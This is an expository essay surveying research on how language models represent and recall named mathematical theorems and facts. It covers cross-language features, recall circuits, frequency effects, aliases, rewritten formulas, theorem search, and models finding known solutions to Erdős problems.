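*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested whether features active in two languages are interchangeable. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems in six languages, writing out their reasoning. The researchers kept the 60 to 202 problems that each model solved correctly in all six languages, and trained autoencoders that allow 128 active features at a time. They then took two solutions to the same problem in different languages, copied the values of the features active in both from one solution to the other, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

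The share of active features that two languages had in common was 87–96 per cent in Gemma but only 4–6 per cent in Llama. In the two Qwen models, it rose from 11–16 per cent in the earliest layers tested to 51–62 per cent in the last. Even in Gemma, copying the values of shared features from one language to the other changed the most likely next token in 18–63 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. A feature can therefore be active in two languages without its values being interchangeable.

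Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of autoencoders with an extra reward for producing similar features for the same problem. This made the features geometrically more similar across languages in nearly every layer. But it reduced the disruption per copied feature in only 39 of the 78 layers tested: all 25 in Qwen, none of the 16 in Gemma, and 14 of the 37 in Llama and Phi. So an autoencoder can make languages look more alike without finding features that are interchangeable between them.

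Some of the overlap also had little to do with mathematics. In the Gemma layer checked with the ordinary autoencoder, values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same problem in another language. The most consistently shared features across the models responded to punctuation at the ends of sentences and to verbs that introduce the answer, rather than to steps in the calculation.

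These results do not prove that the representations are separate. Values from the same problem were less disruptive than values from a different problem in 86 per cent of comparisons, and less disruptive than shuffled values in 93 per cent, so many shared features do carry information specific to the problem. The models also wrote each solution independently, and the researchers matched positions by counting back from the end. A token 50 places from the end in German may belong to a different step from the corresponding token in Chinese, so copying values could be disruptive even if both languages used the same features. The swaps of "small" and "hot" in Haiku avoided this problem because the prompts were short and the researchers knew exactly which word to change.

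## How often a name appears and how well its facts are recalled

Shared features and circuits support the claim that models share concepts across mathematics, code and prose, but they don't show that this sharing is why models recall named ideas so well. A simpler explanation is that models recall famous theorems because those theorems appear so often in their training data. Comparing the two explanations requires knowing how a model gets from a name to a fact.

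The same mathematical facts can appear under names that share only the word "theorem". For example, mathematicians also call the divergence theorem Gauss's theorem or Ostrogradsky's theorem. It equates the total flow of a vector field out of a closed surface with the total divergence of the field inside.

### From a name to a fact

Suppose a model has to continue "The divergence theorem is a result in" with "vector", the first word of "vector calculus". Hundreds of results have "theorem" in their names, and "divergence" has other uses, so the model has to combine the two words. The hidden state at "theorem", the last token of the name, is the first that can represent the whole name.

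Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined this process in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of the name gains many facts about the named thing, mainly from the feedforward networks.
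2. Information about the question, such as "is a result in", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads use that information to extract the matching fact from the name's hidden state.

To test the first step, they applied the logit lens at the last token of each name and measured what share of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". For the divergence theorem, one would expect words such as "flux", "Gauss" and "vector". When they used the average of the name's token embeddings instead, the share was only 4 per cent in GPT-2 and 12 per cent in GPT-J, so most of these facts come from later processing.

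To test the other steps, the researchers blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to earlier positions. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. Attention heads extracted the answer in about 70 per cent of cases, so the three steps do not explain how every fact is recalled.

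Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several partial contributions add up to the answer. In Pythia-2.8B, some attention heads read mainly from the name and promote facts about it regardless of the question. For example, one of these heads still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read mainly from the question and promote many answers of the right type, such as various countries. Mixed heads do both, and the feedforward networks also promote answers of the right type.

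With invented scores for the divergence theorem, the sum might look like this:

| Contribution | vector | flux | algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the name | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the question | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither contribution alone gives "vector" a higher score than every alternative, but the softmax of the totals gives it a probability of 79 per cent. The example also shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of recall when few answers are plausible, because a model with no information about the theorem could still guess a popular field of mathematics from the question.

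### Several routes to one fact

Later studies suggest the process is less orderly. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. They froze the name's hidden state after different layers to find the earliest one at which the model still gave the right answer. This averaged around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

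They then searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name, giving the other layers hidden states from a different name. On average, the sets contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and the layers were often not consecutive. For about 80 per cent of facts, a second set, usually deeper in the model, could also produce the same answer. It isn't clear whether models use these alternative routes when nobody intervenes. Still, the results are evidence against the common view that each fact is stored in one layer.

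Models can apparently retrieve a fact about a named thing without first forming a state from which the full name is easy to recover. Hochman and colleagues inserted the name's hidden state into another prompt and checked whether the model could write out the full name. This worked at some point along only 13 per cent of the main routes in Llama and 9 per cent in Qwen, though the test may miss some representations of identity.

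Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, provide further evidence that information from several places contributes. They trained probes to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed between two names, using the output of attention heads just before the model wrote the second name. The probes were right about 90 per cent of the time with the heads' full output, but only about 65 per cent with the part from the end of the first name.

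The components involved in recall also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early recall depends mainly on feedforward networks in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, but on attention in Qwen models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that instead fill in masked tokens. Restoring eight early feedforward networks recovered most of the name's effect on the answer, and also restoring the first layer's attention recovered nearly all of it.

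These experiments all began with a name and used facts about people, places, companies and products rather than theorems. The formula for the divergence theorem has no final name token at which the model could collect facts, so the model may have to retrieve them differently.

### Model size and topic frequency

If a model learns facts about a name from repeated exposure, it should recall them better when the name is common. Larger models should also recall more. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined both effects in one equation. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Health" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated system checked the 8,913 references against bibliographic databases, and its verdicts agreed with human ratings 94 per cent of the time in a sample. Each reference's quality was its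 authenticity score multiplied by its relevance score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

For 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

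For example, OpenAlex lists 1,222,665 works on climate change. For a model with 70 billion parameters,

*z* = 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.087 − 5.19 ≈ 0.34

so the predicted quality is σ(0.34) ≈ 0.58. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, with only 32 works, *z* is about −1.77 and the predicted quality is 0.15. A model ten times larger gains 1.48 in *z*, as much as it would gain from a topic with about 1,650 times as many works.

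The equation explains 60 per cent of the variance in quality. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and topic frequency adds the other 18. Smith and colleagues suggest that a common concept leaves a stronger signal in the model, and that concepts in superposition interfere with each other less in a larger model. This idea motivated the equation, but they did not derive the sigmoid from it, and other explanations could produce a similar curve.

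The main weakness is that *S* counts scholarly works, not appearances in training data, which Smith and colleagues could not inspect. Topics with a higher *S* also have more correct answers. A model can answer a request about health with any of thousands of famous papers, but it has few to choose from for a request about rural school dropout. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from the number of correct answers.

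Citation counts help with this problem because they belong to individual papers. Among the references each model recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the base version of the 405-billion-parameter model. Larger models therefore recall more papers, including more obscure ones, as one would expect if rare items need more capacity.

The equation also leaves out differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size, but their average quality was 0.32 and 0.05. Making models larger will not soon solve the problem of rare topics either. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are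 far outside the range of the data.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model may fail to answer a question about a rare fact because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve it from that question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object.

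GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent without step-by-step reasoning. In leading models, storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

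Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions. When storage is close to 100 per cent, there is also little room for a difference between rare and common facts. Even so, the recovery through reasoning suggests that frequency affects how easily a model can retrieve a fact, as well as whether it has learned it.

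### When a relation becomes linear

Frequency is also related to how a model represents the link between a name and a fact. For some relations, one matrix *W* and one vector *b* can roughly replace all the processing between the name and the answer:

*o* ≈ *W**s* + *b*

Here *s* is the middle-layer hidden state for a name such as "Miles Davis", and *o* is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The same *W* and *b* must work for other musicians and their instruments.

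Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated such equations for 24 factual relations, using eight examples of each. They tested each equation by using it to edit a name's hidden state so that the model would give an answer that is correct for someone else, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They scored each relation by how often these edits worked. They also counted how often the two names in each fact occurred in the same training sequence, and averaged the counts for each relation.

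The logarithm of that average had a correlation of 0.82 with the score. The correlation was weaker for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59), so how often the names occur together matters more than how often either occurs. The average score exceeded 0.9 for relations whose names occurred together more than about 1,100 times in GPT-J's training data, 2,000 times in OLMo-7B's and 4,400 times in OLMo-1B's. Relations that passed these thresholds early in training usually already had high scores, even after only 41 billion tokens of training.

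The relation between theorems and their fields should therefore be close to linear if names such as "divergence theorem" and "vector calculus" occur together often enough. But recall doesn't require a linear relation. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the correct constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although only 44 per cent of the edits worked and each star occurred with its constellation only about 21 times on average. Nobody has explained this exception. The study also can't show that frequency made the relations linear, because it compares existing relations, which differ in more than frequency.

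### One fact under several names

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, the main test of whether recall depends on a particular name. Its questions are built from Wikipedia redirects, which take someone who looks up "NYT", for example, to "The New York Times". The test combines 14,672 facts of 16 types, such as occupation and place of birth, with 15,888 alternative names. Each comparison changes only the name and keeps the fact and the wording of the question the same.

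Most of the redirects are aliases and abbreviations (8,667), spelling variants (4,928) or common errors (2,884), with some overlap. The researchers removed alternative names that exactly matched the label of something else in Wikidata, the database that supplied the facts. They asked every question in two wordings and gave the models 15 sample questions and answers about other types of fact.

All 13 models (four versions each of Pythia and OLMo 2, two of OpenSciRef, and one each of Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini) sometimes got a question right under one name and wrong under another. Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It also named the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one when asked about him by his nickname, "Pepillo II". The title of a Wikipedia article is therefore not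 always the best name for retrieving a fact.

Spelling variants changed the outcome least often. For example, Pythia-12B named Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Aliases and abbreviations changed it most often, and common errors were generally in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult, while long versions of names were easier, perhaps because they often contain words from the usual name. Within a model family, larger models were usually more consistent. The pattern was much the same with the second wording of the questions.

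In a preliminary test, Nishida and colleagues added alternative names to PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity. They tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs of questions, each pair using the usual name and an alternative. Switching names changed whether the model answered correctly in 23.7 per cent of pairs, but in most of the rest it was wrong under both names. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly with the usual name, it got about 40 per cent wrong with the alternative.

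Some of these failures may come from ambiguity rather than poor recall. The alternative names include surnames, given names and short names, and a surname can refer to several people even if it matches no database label exactly. The model may also not have learned that the names refer to the same person. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same person, its balanced accuracy was 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. It rejected most true matches. Pythia-12B was not trained to answer questions, so the low score may reflect difficulty with yes-or-no questions more than its representations.

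The divergence theorem is also called Gauss's theorem and Ostrogradsky's theorem, and these aliases are harder for a model than spelling variants. Changing "Gauss's theorem" to "Gauss' theorem" should matter little, but a model that can state facts about the divergence theorem might fail when asked about "Ostrogradsky's theorem". "Gauss's theorem" is also ambiguous, since Gauss proved many theorems.

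### Partial pooling across names

These failures show that names are not fully interchangeable, but what a model learns under one name might still help it with another. This would be *partial pooling*. If *n* counts mentions in the training text, one simple way to write it is

useful mentions = *n*(this name) + ρ × *n*(other names)

Suppose each mention of a concept under one name adds ρ to the effective count for each of its other names. If ρ is 0, the model learns about each name separately, and if ρ is 1, all mentions count equally. Pooling mentions in this way should help rare names most. For example, suppose the training text mentions the divergence theorem 900 times by that name, 90 times as Gauss's theorem and 10 times as Ostrogradsky's theorem. With ρ = 0.2, the effective count for "Ostrogradsky's theorem" is 10 + 0.2 × 990 = 208, about 21 times its own count, while the count for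 "divergence theorem" rises only from 900 to 920.

Nishida and colleagues looked for pooling in the ten models whose training data they could examine. They used software to find names in the text and identify what each referred to. For each question, they counted how often the text mentioned the subject by the name in the question and how often it did so by any name. They then computed *partial correlations*, which measure how strongly one count is related to accuracy after accounting for the other count. If learning is fully separate for each name, the total count should have no partial correlation with accuracy, and if pooling is complete, the count for the name in the question should have none.

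The table gives the partial correlations for four of the models:

| Model | Usual name: total count | Usual name: own count | Other names: total count | Other names: own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

In all ten models, the total count helped predict accuracy even after accounting for the name's own count, for both usual and alternative names. This remained true for alternative names when the researchers kept only those with more than ten mentions. For most models, an alternative name's own count also helped predict accuracy. The results for alternative names therefore fit partial pooling better than separate learning or complete pooling.

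The effects are small, though. A partial correlation of 0.146 corresponds to only about 2 per cent of the remaining variation in accuracy. The analysis also covers only about a seventh of the questions, because the researchers had to leave out names that the software never found in the training text.

The total number of mentions across a person's names could also predict accuracy even if the model learned about each name separately instead of pooling them. A person whom many documents mention under several names probably has longer biographies, which state more facts next to each name. The counts wouldn't reflect this because they record mentions of names, not statements of the fact. Measurement error could also explain the result. If the software often misses or misidentifies a particular name, the total may be a better estimate of how much the model read about that person under any name.

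An experiment could rule these out by using invented theorems with two names each and controlling how often each fact appears under each name. Gaber and colleagues did something similar with two copies of English. Their score is in effect 100 × ρ, and it rose as the copies shared more tokens. Aliases in ordinary English share all the words around them, so substantial pooling would be unsurprising, but nobody has measured ρ for them this way.

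In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on a version of English Wikipedia in which they had labelled what each name, description and pronoun referred to. The models learned facts better when the text named the subject than when it used phrases such as "the team". A sentence that refers to the divergence theorem only as "the theorem" may therefore teach a model less about it than one that gives its name.

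Hidden states could show more directly where pooling occurs. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examines whether mentions of the same person or thing cluster, even when the names differ. It finds that identity information occupies a small subspace in early layers, where the model also adds facts about a name to that name's hidden state. If "divergence theorem" and "Ostrogradsky's theorem" had similar hidden states there, later layers could extract the same facts from both. *RedirectQA* did not examine hidden states, so it can't show whether its models work this way.

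### Is frequency enough?

Recall does not generally require links between prose, mathematics and code. Models can recall scholarly references and people's birthplaces, which are rarely expressed as formulas or programs, and they recall them better when they appear more often. A model could also learn from textbook prose alone that the divergence theorem belongs to vector calculus. Good recall of famous theorems is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a representation that spans several kinds of text.

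The frequency of exact wording also matters, even in tasks that don't ask about a named thing. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) tested Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and counted how often seven-token sequences from the test questions appeared in the training data. Models usually did better on questions with common wording, by up to 20 per cent on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms, which are usually rarer, lowered accuracy by 16 to 27.5 per cent on three tests that depend on general knowledge and context. Some synonyms may have been unnatural or slightly wrong, but another model judged that about 95 per cent of a sample of the changed sentences kept their meaning.

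How often a name appears does not fully explain how well a model recalls the facts associated with it. *RedirectQA* suggests that mentions of "The New York Times" also help models answer questions about "NYT", though the evidence is correlational. Such help would not be expected if models learned only which strings follow which. However, this would be a link between two names in prose, not between prose and a formula or program.

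For theorems, the effect of a name's frequency is hard to separate from the effect of its links to formulas and code. A famous theorem appears in more textbooks, lecture notes, formulas and programs, often in the same document as its name. For example, engineers use the divergence theorem to derive the equations behind many fluid simulations, so its name can appear in comments beside the code. A model trained on more mentions of the name may therefore also have more opportunities to connect it with the theorem's other forms.

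Smith and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues, and Nishida and colleagues counted works or mentions without separating prose from code or notation. The Pile, the training data for Pythia, includes code repositories and scientific papers, so researchers could count mentions in each. If mentions in code predicted accuracy on prose questions after accounting for mentions in prose, that would suggest the model pools what it learns from different kinds of text. Fame could produce the same correlation, however. A firmer test would use invented theorems and move some mentions from prose into code while keeping the total fixed.

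## Recognising a theorem when its usual form is changed

The frequency and alias tests all gave the model a name to start from. Recognising a theorem from a formula alone is harder, especially when the formula is written in an unusual way. A model that relies on string matching should fail on versions of a formula it has not seen, whereas one that uses a shared representation should recognise the theorem in any version it can parse.

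### Theorems in disguise

In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested whether language models recognise named theorems from Wikipedia when their usual form is changed. They started from 2,456 pages and kept 737 theorems whose content fits into a formula. GPT-5 Pro then rewrote the formulas into 29,480 versions, an average of 40 per theorem, which should all be logically equivalent to the originals.

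One type of rewriting replaces an inequality with a claim that some number exists:

*a* ≤ *b* becomes "there is an *s* ≥ 0 such that *b* = *a* + *s*"

If *a* ≤ *b*, then *s* = *b* − *a* has the required property. Conversely, if such an *s* exists, *b* cannot be smaller than *a*. As an illustration, take the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, √(*xy*) ≤ (*x* + *y*)/2 for non-negative *x* and *y*. It becomes

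there is an *s* ≥ 0 such that (*x* + *y*)/2 = √(*xy*) + *s*

For *x* = 2 and *y* = 8, the geometric mean *a* is 4 and the arithmetic mean *b* is 5, so *s* = *b* − *a* = 1. Another rewriting turns the inequality *a* ≤ *b* into an optimisation problem, in which the smallest value of (*b* − *a* − *s*)² over all *s* ≥ 0 must be zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each version was equivalent to the original. Where the rule was simple enough to encode, the program Z3 also searched for a case where only one of the two was true, and found none. The researchers checked 100 versions by hand and found no errors.

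To choose theorems for the test, Mazdarani and Toxtli gave six models the theorems' names and asked whether they knew each one and what it stated. They picked 160 theorems that all six reported knowing, with six versions of each, for a total of 960 questions. The models then saw only the rewritten statement and had to name the theorem or answer "NONE". The table gives the results in per cent:

| Model | Correct name | Another name | No name |
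|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.73 | 21.46 | 17.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.81 | 9.17 | 38.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.50 | 17.81 | 29.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.98 | 6.04 | 46.98 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.88 | 3.12 | 50.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.15 | 2.29 | 86.56 |

A score of 61 per cent is hard to explain by simple string matching, unless many of the rewritten formulas also appear in the training data, which Mazdarani and Toxtli could not check. But the models also failed to recognise many theorems that they had described as familiar. Scores varied with the type of rewriting, and the average across the six models was 37.9 per cent for optimisation problems and about 45 per cent for counting identities and statements about probability.

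The scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. Models were supposed to answer "NONE" if they could not responsibly name a theorem, although every question had an answer. GPT-OSS named a theorem only 129 times, but 83 per cent of those names were correct, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. Mathematical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain why Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over these two was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for six questions being about the same theorem.

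### A second attempt, with and without hints

Some of the failures were recoverable. Mazdarani and Toxtli gave three open models a second attempt whenever the first produced no name or an answer in the wrong format. On the second attempt, the model received either no further information, the theorem's field of mathematics, or the type of rewriting. They also tested each method on 960 invalid statements, for which the right answer was "NONE". The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the number of invalid statements for which the model named a theorem in brackets:

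| Model | First attempt | Retry only | Field given | Type of rewriting given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.88 | 74.90 (0) | 77.50 (0) | 73.65 (0) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.81 | 60.83 (93) | 70.10 (0) | 59.48 (117) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.98 | 58.33 (185) | 63.12 (329) | 60.73 (88) |

These scores could not fall, because the researchers kept every correct first answer. A retry alone accounts for much of the improvement. For Qwen, the retry may mostly have fixed the format, since 25 per cent of its first answers were malformed. Compared with a retry alone, naming the field added 2.6 points for Qwen, 9.3 for Gemma 3 12B and 4.8 for Gemma 3 27B.

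A phrase such as "number theory" may help a model connect a formula to a name it has learned. But it also leaves fewer theorems to guess from, and Gemma 3 27B became much more likely to name a theorem for an invalid statement when given such a phrase.

### Did the rewriting cause the failures?

The models in *TREAT* never had to name a theorem from its standard formula, which is the study's biggest gap. The preliminary questions went from the name to the content, whereas the test went from a formula to the name. Models that learn a link in one direction often fail in the other, a problem known as the reversal curse. GPT-5.4 Pro failed 39 per cent of the questions, and it might have failed some of those even with the usual formula. The test therefore can't show how much rewriting a theorem lowers scores, although it does measure how often models recognise the rewritten versions.

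The models also reported their own familiarity, and nobody graded the short summaries they gave. Asking models to list every theorem they know would not be a better check. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models 30,000 times each for 20 theorems and counted the distinct, verifiable theorems in each model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 120, while a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters listed 1,035. The small model is unlikely to have known almost nine times as many theorems, and it is more likely that Claude kept repeating the famous ones.

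Li and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many theorems have appeared only once or twice, many others have probably not appeared yet. GPT-4o had listed fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 (702 against 868), but its estimated total was higher (1,189 against 1,064). The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still only 201. Both the counts and the estimates rose when the researchers made the models' output more random, so both measures reflect variety of output as well as knowledge.

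Some of the rewritten statements are artificial. Textbooks rarely present the inequality of the two means as an optimisation problem, so a model's failure to recognise it in that form is weak evidence of how the model handles the notation mathematicians use.

Logical equivalence is also weak evidence that a formula still expresses the same theorem, because a theorem is true under its own assumptions and therefore equivalent to anything else that is true under them. Simple rules such as *b* = *a* + *s* avoid this problem because they keep both sides of the original inequality. But 415 of the 960 questions used characterisations of a theorem or intermediate steps from its proof, which Z3 often could not check. An intermediate step may also appear in the proofs of several theorems, but the scoring accepted only one theorem's name and its variants.

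### Searching by words or by formulas

Linking formulas to words also matters for search engines, because mathematicians often describe the result they want in words while papers state it in symbols. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, built a search engine for 9.2 million theorems, lemmas and other results, nearly all from research papers. They had DeepSeek V3 summarise each result in up to four sentences without symbols. A second model, the *embedder*, turned each summary into a vector, and the engine returned the results whose vectors were closest to the vector of the user's query.

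Three mathematicians tested the search engine by writing 111 queries describing theorems they knew, without looking at the summaries. With an embedder of 300 million parameters, the right theorem was among the first 20 results for 25.2 per cent of queries when the engine compared them with the summaries. The figure was 9.0 per cent when it compared them with the original LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. With an embedder of 8 billion parameters, the figure for summaries was 45.0 per cent.

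With web search, ChatGPT 5.2 scored 19.8 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.0 per cent. But the scoring was strict, and counted the right theorem as a miss if the model gave the wrong theorem number from the paper.

Better summaries also improved the search. On a smaller collection of 7,356 results, the right theorem was in the top 20 for 73.7 per cent of queries when a DeepSeek model wrote the summaries and 84.2 per cent when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them. Both tests used the same embedder.

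These results show that words can effectively link a query to a theorem. One user wanted a reference for a structure theorem about certain Lie algebras and had skimmed a hundred-page source several times without finding it. A search using a one-sentence description returned the theorem as the first result.

These results are much weaker evidence about how a language model recalls theorems from its own training. The queries were in ordinary language, which gave the summaries an obvious advantage over LaTeX, and Alexander and colleagues did not test queries written as formulas. They also compared LaTeX with summaries only for the smallest embedder, and a larger one might narrow the gap. DeepSeek V3 wrote its summaries from the LaTeX, so a large model can evidently translate formulas into words, a step the small embedder needed done beforehand.

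The engine's results also depend on details of wording unrelated to the concept. Short queries such as "Landau equation" worked badly, and repeating them ("Landau equation Landau equation") substantially improved the results.

### Finding the theorem a proof needs

Mathematicians doing research may reach a step in a proof that needs an outside result without knowing which theorem they are looking for. They have to work out what kind of result they need, find it and check that it applies. *Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 860 such steps from 631 papers and uses 200 of them as a test. The model sees each proof up to the point where the original paper cites another work. It can send one query to Google Scholar, look at the first 20 results and open one source. It must then state a theorem from that source that justifies the next step. Any suitable theorem counts, even if the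 original paper cites a different one.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 14 successes out of 200 (7.0 per cent), and the other six models scored between 1.0 and 3.5 per cent. An AI judge decided which answers were correct, and a person who later checked all 45 successes rejected three.

Finding a real theorem was much easier than finding one that applied. In 83 cases, Grok 4 gave a statement that its source supported, but only seven of those statements justified the proof step. In one case, a proof needed a theorem guaranteeing a very large number of small, fully connected groups of points in a network. GPT-5.2 found a true theorem on the same topic with similar assumptions, but the theorem's conclusion was too weak.

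Models sometimes missed a theorem because the paper containing it used different words from the paper that needed it. A proof about cubic threefolds, a family of geometric shapes, needed a theorem comparing two ways of dividing a space into cones. All seven models searched for "monodromy", a term that fits the subject of the proof, and none found the theorem. When Lyu and colleagues gave them the right paper, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 found the theorem in it.

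In another case, all seven models recognised that a proof about fluids needed a compactness theorem, which guarantees that a sequence of approximate solutions has a convergent subsequence. Most searched for "Aubin–Lions", a standard result of this type, and found real compactness theorems that did not fit the proof. The name was too general to distinguish the theorem they needed from similar ones.

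Even a distinctive name did not always help. One proof relied on a 1983 paper by Tulenbaev, and six of the seven queries included that surname, but none of the models found a usable source. The cause may have been poor indexing by the search engine rather than any model's representation of the theorem.

Vocabulary was not the only obstacle. The researchers were able to supply the cited paper in 71 of Claude's 200 cases, and Claude still succeeded in only nine of them. The test allows only one query and one source, which makes it harder than real research. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so current ones may do better.

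### Known results under another field's vocabulary

Models have done better when they could search repeatedly and read whole papers. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects first-hand accounts from mathematicians and scientists who used the model, including several cases in which it found a known result stated in unfamiliar terms.

The clearest examples involve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A public website lists more than a thousand of them, and some listed as open had been solved decades earlier in papers that few people remembered. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more.

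Problem 515 asks about a function *f* that is smooth everywhere on the complex plane (an *entire* function) and is not a polynomial. Is there a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0? GPT-5 found the answer in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The paper is about integrals of e^(−*F*), where *F* is a *subharmonic* function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never greater than its average around the circle. The logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic, and so is any positive multiple of it. Setting *F* = λ log |*f*| gives

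e^(−*F*) = |*f*|^(−λ)

and the paper's result therefore answers the question. Someone searching for the integral in Erdős's notation would probably never have found it.

For a weaker version of problem 750, GPT-5 also had to supply a short argument. The problem needs a set of about half the points in a network with no links between them. The paper GPT-5 found instead guarantees that nearly all the points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group must contain nearly half of all the points, which is enough.

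A model can also find the name that another field uses for an idea. Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had proved a theorem about what they called ratio covers. A ratio cover is a smaller selection from a set of points. For every point in the set, some selected point is at least 1/α times as large in every coordinate, where α is fixed. Given the theorem and its context, GPT-5 described a ratio cover as essentially an approximate Pareto set, a concept from optimisation with several competing goals, and cited a paper from 2000. The connection led the mathematicians to extend their theorem.

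*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports similar cases. In one, Gemini recognised that a step in a network problem amounted to a map that never increases distances, which let it apply the Kirszbraun extension theorem, a result from a different branch of mathematics.

Literature searches on the Erdős problems soon became common. Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" list since October 2025, mostly by finding existing work. In a separate screening of 700 problems listed as open, a model and human experts addressed 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the model had found earlier solutions to eight of them.

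An apparently new proof can turn out to be of a known result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a model's proof of Erdős problem 397, which turned out to have been an exam question for selecting China's 2012 mathematical olympiad team. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a reviewer who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving found none for problem 728.

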